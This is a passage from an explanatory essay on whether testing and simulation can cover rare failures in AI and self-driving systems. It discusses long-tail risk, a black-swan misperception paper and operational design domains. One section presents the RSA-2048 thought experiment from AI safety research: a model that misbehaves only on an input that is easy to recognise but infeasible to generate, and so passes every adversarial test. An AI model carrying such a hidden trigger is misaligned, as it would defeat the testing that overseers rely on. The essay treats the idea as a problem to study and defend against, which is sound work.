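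The objection holds for direct requests, but language models and search programs can still produce events that the engineers did not foresee. Engineers can't aim for a particular event that nobody has conceived of, or know whether their search has missed it.

### Are there too many rare events to fix?

The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing failures as they occur can't deal with a large collection of rare ones. Its premises are that much of the harm comes from rare failures and that these differ so much that fixing one does not prevent the next.

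The essay begins with an imaginary fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. It pays out around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around $N$ million come once every $N^{1.5}$ months. After each large fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire, and it eventually eliminates 95% of them. The essay concludes that the expected loss is still infinite, because the enormous fires remain.

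This conclusion depends on what "around $N$ million" means. The most natural reading is that claims exceed $N$ million in a given month with probability $N^{-1.5}$, for $N$ of at least 1. The average loss is then finite, at $3 million a month. The share of it that comes from months with claims above $t$ million is

$$\frac{1}{3}\int_t^\infty x \cdot 1.5\,x^{-2.5}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Eliminating the smallest 95% of claims removes every claim below about $7.4 million. By this formula, 37% of the average loss remains, or about $1.1 million a month. The company now makes a profit, so fixing the common problems was well worth doing, but the remaining losses come from a small number of large fires.

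Commenters on the essay pointed out that an insurer's losses have an upper limit. The author agreed that most harms are bounded and said the usual problem is the total frequency of many unrelated rare events.

The essay's driving example is closer to that problem. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in a new way, the essay counts $100^6$, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. That total includes each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.19 billion distinct groups, still far too many to fix one at a time.

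One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Suppose 100 common kinds of failure cause 99% of crashes and a billion rare kinds cause the rest. Fixing the common kinds would prevent nearly all crashes, even though almost every kind of failure would remain. Another commenter argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which may be very low but isn't zero.

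Koopman also thinks the useful question is whether companies can catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He expects this to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all, partly because new training may fail to fix even a known problem. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that end-to-end systems make bad behaviour harder to correct, because engineers have to work out which training data would change it. He expects generated data to help with some new combinations but probably not to be enough.

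The essay gives a good reason not to expect complete coverage from fixing failures one at a time, but it doesn't establish how much risk the unfixed failures pose. That risk depends on how often they occur in total and how often one fix also prevents related failures, and counting the possibilities doesn't measure either.

### Can an input be easy to recognise but impossible to generate?

In a thought experiment from AI safety research, a model's training includes a program that searches for inputs that make the model behave badly. The model behaves badly only when it receives an input that is easy to recognise but infeasible to construct. The program will never find the failure, so passing every test does not guarantee good behaviour.

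The example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Multiplying the primes to check them is quick, but finding them is extremely hard. For a number as small as 8,051, finding the factors 83 and 97 already takes longer than multiplying them. A model could behave well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Even with a complete description of this rule, the searching program could be unable to write that input. If somebody factors the number years later, the model could fail in use.

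A possible solution is to let the search program change the model's internal signals. It could then set the signal that means "these factors are correct" without finding the factors. Similarly, engineers could signal to a car's planning software that there is deep water ahead without generating realistic camera and lidar data. This would test the planner's response, but not whether the car would detect the water.

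Changing internal signals can also produce failures that no real input could cause, so engineers may reject a safe model. If the dangerous rule is spread through the model in a complicated way, the search may not find the right signals to change.

The cryptographic example does not show that floods or landslides are infeasible to generate. A less extreme version is more relevant to such road hazards. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year of searching would reach about the 24th, and a thousand times as much computing would add only ten more. The 40th would take about 35,000 years to find, but a car could encounter it tomorrow. The thought experiment rules out a universal guarantee from testing inputs, but a search could still find many useful failures.

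### What if people dismiss the wrong events?

People usually decide which events to generate by judging how likely and harmful each one is. If they wrongly think a dangerous event is impossible, they will leave it out, and generating more examples of other events won't correct the mistake.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that this can happen even when the world itself does not change. They model an agent that chooses an action $a$ in a state $s$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, which is negative for a loss. The agent perceives this reward as $u(R)$ and also misperceives probabilities. Their definition of a black swan in an unchanging world has two conditions. The first is that the agent greatly underestimates the loss:

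$$R(s,a) - u(R(s,a)) < -C$$

Here $C$ is a large positive constant. If the true reward is −1,000, the perceived reward is −100, and $C$ is 500, the difference is −900 and the condition holds. The second condition is that the event has a small but positive probability, while the agent perceives it as impossible.

Lee and colleagues prove that, as the agent gains experience, its estimates converge on the value of the world as it perceives it. Under certain conditions, however, the gap between perceived and true value stays above a fixed amount no matter how much experience the agent gains, because it interprets that experience through the same mistaken perception.

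The reader who would treat a wall of water as a sensor failure also called the event "too rare to worry about". If a company's labellers deleted every such reading as a fault, its records would contain no waves, however far its cars drove. A car trained on those records would treat a wave as impossible and stop, even when a wave was likely enough that retreating would be the better choice.

Lee and colleagues also prove that misperception does not change the best choice in their model when there is only one step, because the distortion keeps rewards in the same order. This result offers little reassurance about the wave, because how bad it is to stop depends on what happens next.

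Lee and colleagues conclude that people need to correct their perception more often when it is badly distorted or when the events they neglect are more frequent. They could do this by having some people invent catastrophes and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A random search also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which events are likely, but it can find only events that the simulator can represent.

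The paper's main real-world example is the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. Lee and colleagues argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the 72 hours before it declared bankruptcy. This is one interpretation of one event, so it doesn't show how often misperception causes disasters. But the argument undermines Templeton's expectation that developers will eventually simulate every strange event. If developers work through their list in order of perceived importance, they may never reach the events they wrongly dismiss.

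### Coverage within a defined domain

To guarantee coverage, an engineer must first define everything to be covered. The nine scenes include every pair of values for 40 attributes because the engineer listed the attributes in advance. Similarly, good detection is possible under the learnability theorems when the unfamiliar inputs are suitably restricted, but not over every possible domain.

Safety engineers have the same requirement. Hodge and colleagues note that traditional safety assurance needs most safety knowledge in advance. A car with level 5 autonomy can drive anywhere in any conditions, so its operational design domain is the whole real world. Guaranteeing coverage for it would require a complete list of what can happen on a road.

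A company can make the task easier by limiting the conditions in which its cars drive. If it kept them off low coastal roads during tsunami warnings, its engineers would have less need to generate tsunami examples, though a wave could still arrive before the warning.
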